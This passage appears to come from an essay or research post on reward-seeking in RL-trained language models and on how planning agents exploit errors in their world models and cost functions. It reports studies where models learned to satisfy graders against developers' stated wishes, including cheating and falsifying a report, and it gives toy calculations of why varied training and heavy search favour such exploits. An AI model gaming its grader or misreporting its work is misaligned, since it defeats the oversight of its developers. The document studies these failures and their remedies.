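| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
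| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In the first column, the documents also stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, so the late model usually went against its developers. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15.

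*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. Together, the two results suggest that the effect depends on the model or its training, but they do not show which difference matters.

The variety of the training tasks may matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

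Suppose a model can succeed at each task either through a habit specific to that task or by working out what the grader rewards, which we can call reward-seeking. At first, each habit is 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. Training runs for 100 rounds, and each round makes whatever succeeded 10 per cent stronger.

| Number of tasks | Growth of each habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Which is stronger at the end? |
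|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,781-fold | 13,781-fold | The habit, by 1,000 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.6-fold | 13,781-fold | Reward-seeking, by about 5 to 1 |

With ten tasks, each habit gets only ten rounds of practice, while reward-seeking gets all 100. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly from task to task and works as well as the habits. *Physics of RL*, an online post with a more careful toy model, also finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before reward-seeking overtakes the habits.

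### Why a planner finds its world model's mistakes

LeCun's planner seeks a low cost from its first plan, without needing varied training. Mistakes in either the world model or the critic can give a bad plan a low predicted cost, so the planner's search can find both kinds.

This can happen even when the cost is perfect and the model is right on average. Suppose the robot knows a detour well and correctly predicts that it costs 14. All its other plans go through an unfamiliar part of the warehouse and actually cost 20. Its predictions for these plans have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.

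| Unfamiliar plans compared | Lowest predicted cost among them, on average | What the robot usually chooses | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.9 | Detour | 14 |
| 100 | 15.0 | Detour | 14 |
| 1,000 | 13.5 | Unfamiliar plan | 20 |
| 10,000 | 12.3 | Unfamiliar plan | 20 |

The world model and the cost are the same in every row, so the extra search alone makes the robot worse off. Real planners already search on this scale. The planner used for simple simulated tasks in *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 before choosing a plan. These candidates are not independent, because each round samples near the best of the previous one, but that can also concentrate the search around a mistake that looks promising. A planner that follows the slope of the cost can also be drawn to such a mistake if the slope leads there.

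LeCun's agent looks again after its first action, which corrects many errors before they do harm. If the robot turns towards the unfamiliar aisle and sees that it is blocked, it can turn back. But looking again cannot undo an action that has already hurt someone, and each new round of planning gives the optimiser another chance to find a different error.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, give a mathematical bound on how much such errors can cost. They measure a plan by its chance of reaching the goal, and its regret by how far that chance falls short of the best plan's. Let R(a) measure how badly the trained model captures the effects of action a. For a single step,

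expected regret ≤ 2c × √(largest R(a) for any action)

For a plan of T steps, the bound is

expected regret ≤ 2cT × √(largest R(a) for any action)

Here c is a constant, possibly larger in the second case, that depends on how common the starting and goal states are.

The bound uses the worst action rather than the average one because the planner can choose any action. Suppose c is 1 and the robot has 100 possible actions. If R(a) is 0.0001 for all of them, the regret from one step is at most 0.02. If R(a) is 0.25 for one action and 0.0001 for the other 99, the bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. The average R(a) is still only about 0.003, so an engineer who reported only the model's average error would miss the problem.

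Longer plans also weaken the guarantee. With R(a) at 0.0001 everywhere, the bound is 0.2 for ten steps and reaches 1 at fifty. Cui and colleagues show that a larger latent state preserves more information but also requires more data to learn accurately, so enlarging it is not a simple fix.

The theorem's bound allows a planner to choose the worst action, but the theorem does not prove that it will. For plans of several steps, the theorem also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true when a worker may or may not step aside. Regret measures only missed goals, so a plan that reached the dock by running someone over would have no regret. A guarantee for LeCun's guardrails would therefore need a different theorem.

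### Remedies for planners

The most direct remedy is to penalise uncertainty in the robot's predicted costs. In the detour example, adding 4 to the predicted cost of every unfamiliar plan means that an error must exceed five standard deviations to mislead the robot. With 10,000 plans, the chance of finding such an error is about 0.3 per cent. However, the robot has to identify which plans are unfamiliar, and Cao and Bansal's simulated car showed that several predictors can agree and all be wrong.

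The randomness that Ha and Schmidhuber added works on a similar principle, because a trick that depends on one precise error is less likely to work when predictions are noisy. But too much randomness made practice too hard, and the agent survived for less time in the real game at a temperature of 1.30 than at 1.15.

For more complicated worlds, they suggested letting the agent act, adding the results to the training data and retraining the model. This targets the errors that the agent's own choices expose. It works well when a failure means a lost game or a dropped crate. But when a guardrail depends on the model, a robot may have to hurt someone before the model learns that the plan was dangerous, unless engineers can reproduce the mistake safely in a simulation.

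Other remedies are meant to improve the planner's representation of the world. Byrd and colleagues added two plain coloured rectangles to the images in four simulated tasks and tested LeWorldModel, the joint-embedding planner that scores plans by their distance from a goal. They compared it with their own version, CF-JEPA, which splits the latent state into two parts. Training puts whatever the agent's actions affect into one part and everything else into the other, and the planner uses only the first part. The table gives the success rates.

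| Task | LeWorldModel, clean images | LeWorldModel, with rectangles | CF-JEPA, clean images | CF-JEPA, with rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 86% | 7% | 61% | 48% |
| Pushing a block | 96% | 1% | 78% | 87% |
| Moving a cube | 74% | 42% | 81% | 85% |
| Crossing between two rooms | 87% | 33% | 95% | 95% |

LeWorldModel failed here because its latent state had lost much of the information the planner needed, not because a strong search had found a rare error. The result still shows how easily a planner's own model can mislead it, even when its goal is correct. The remedy worked well on three of the four tasks.

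But it could create a new problem for a guardrail. A person walking across the aisle moves whether or not the robot does anything, so training might put that person in the same part of the latent state as the coloured rectangles. A planner that ignored this part would also ignore the person. LeCun's intrinsic cost would need to take both parts as input, and the world model would need to predict both accurately.

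### How far the evidence from language models carries over

The evidence on over-optimised reward models applies most directly to hardwired costs. LeCun's planner works much as best-of-n does: it generates candidates, scores each one and picks the best-scoring one. If the distress term is a frozen network trained on people's ratings, it is very close to a reward model, and there is good reason to expect that more search will eventually make the robot's choices worse. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, so a better classifier should let the robot safely search more. But the classifier stays fixed after installation, while the planner may keep improving.

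Cost terms for battery charge and contact force leave fewer gaps for a stronger planner to find, because sensors measure almost exactly what the designers care about. With these terms, it may instead get better at avoiding collisions. Pan and colleagues' results depend on the reward being wrong in a way that matters, and where the reward is right, more capability should help.

A more capable agent will usually have a more accurate world model, which removes some of the mistakes that misled the Doom agent. That accuracy also makes gaps in the cost easier to exploit, because the robot can predict more reliably that a plan will score well. If engineers improved the world model and the search together, they might see fewer accidents from bad predictions but more cases in which the robot did exactly what a flawed cost term rewarded.

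The findings on reward-seeking apply least to LeCun's agent. Højmark and colleagues asked whether training had led a model to work for its grader when its developers wanted something else. There is little need to ask this about the main part of LeCun's agent, because engineers can read the cost that the planner minimises, whereas researchers have to infer a language model's aims from its behaviour. The configurator lacks this advantage. If engineers trained it with rewards on many varied tasks, it would be under the same pressures as o3 and could learn to set the task weights to score well on whatever its own grader measured.
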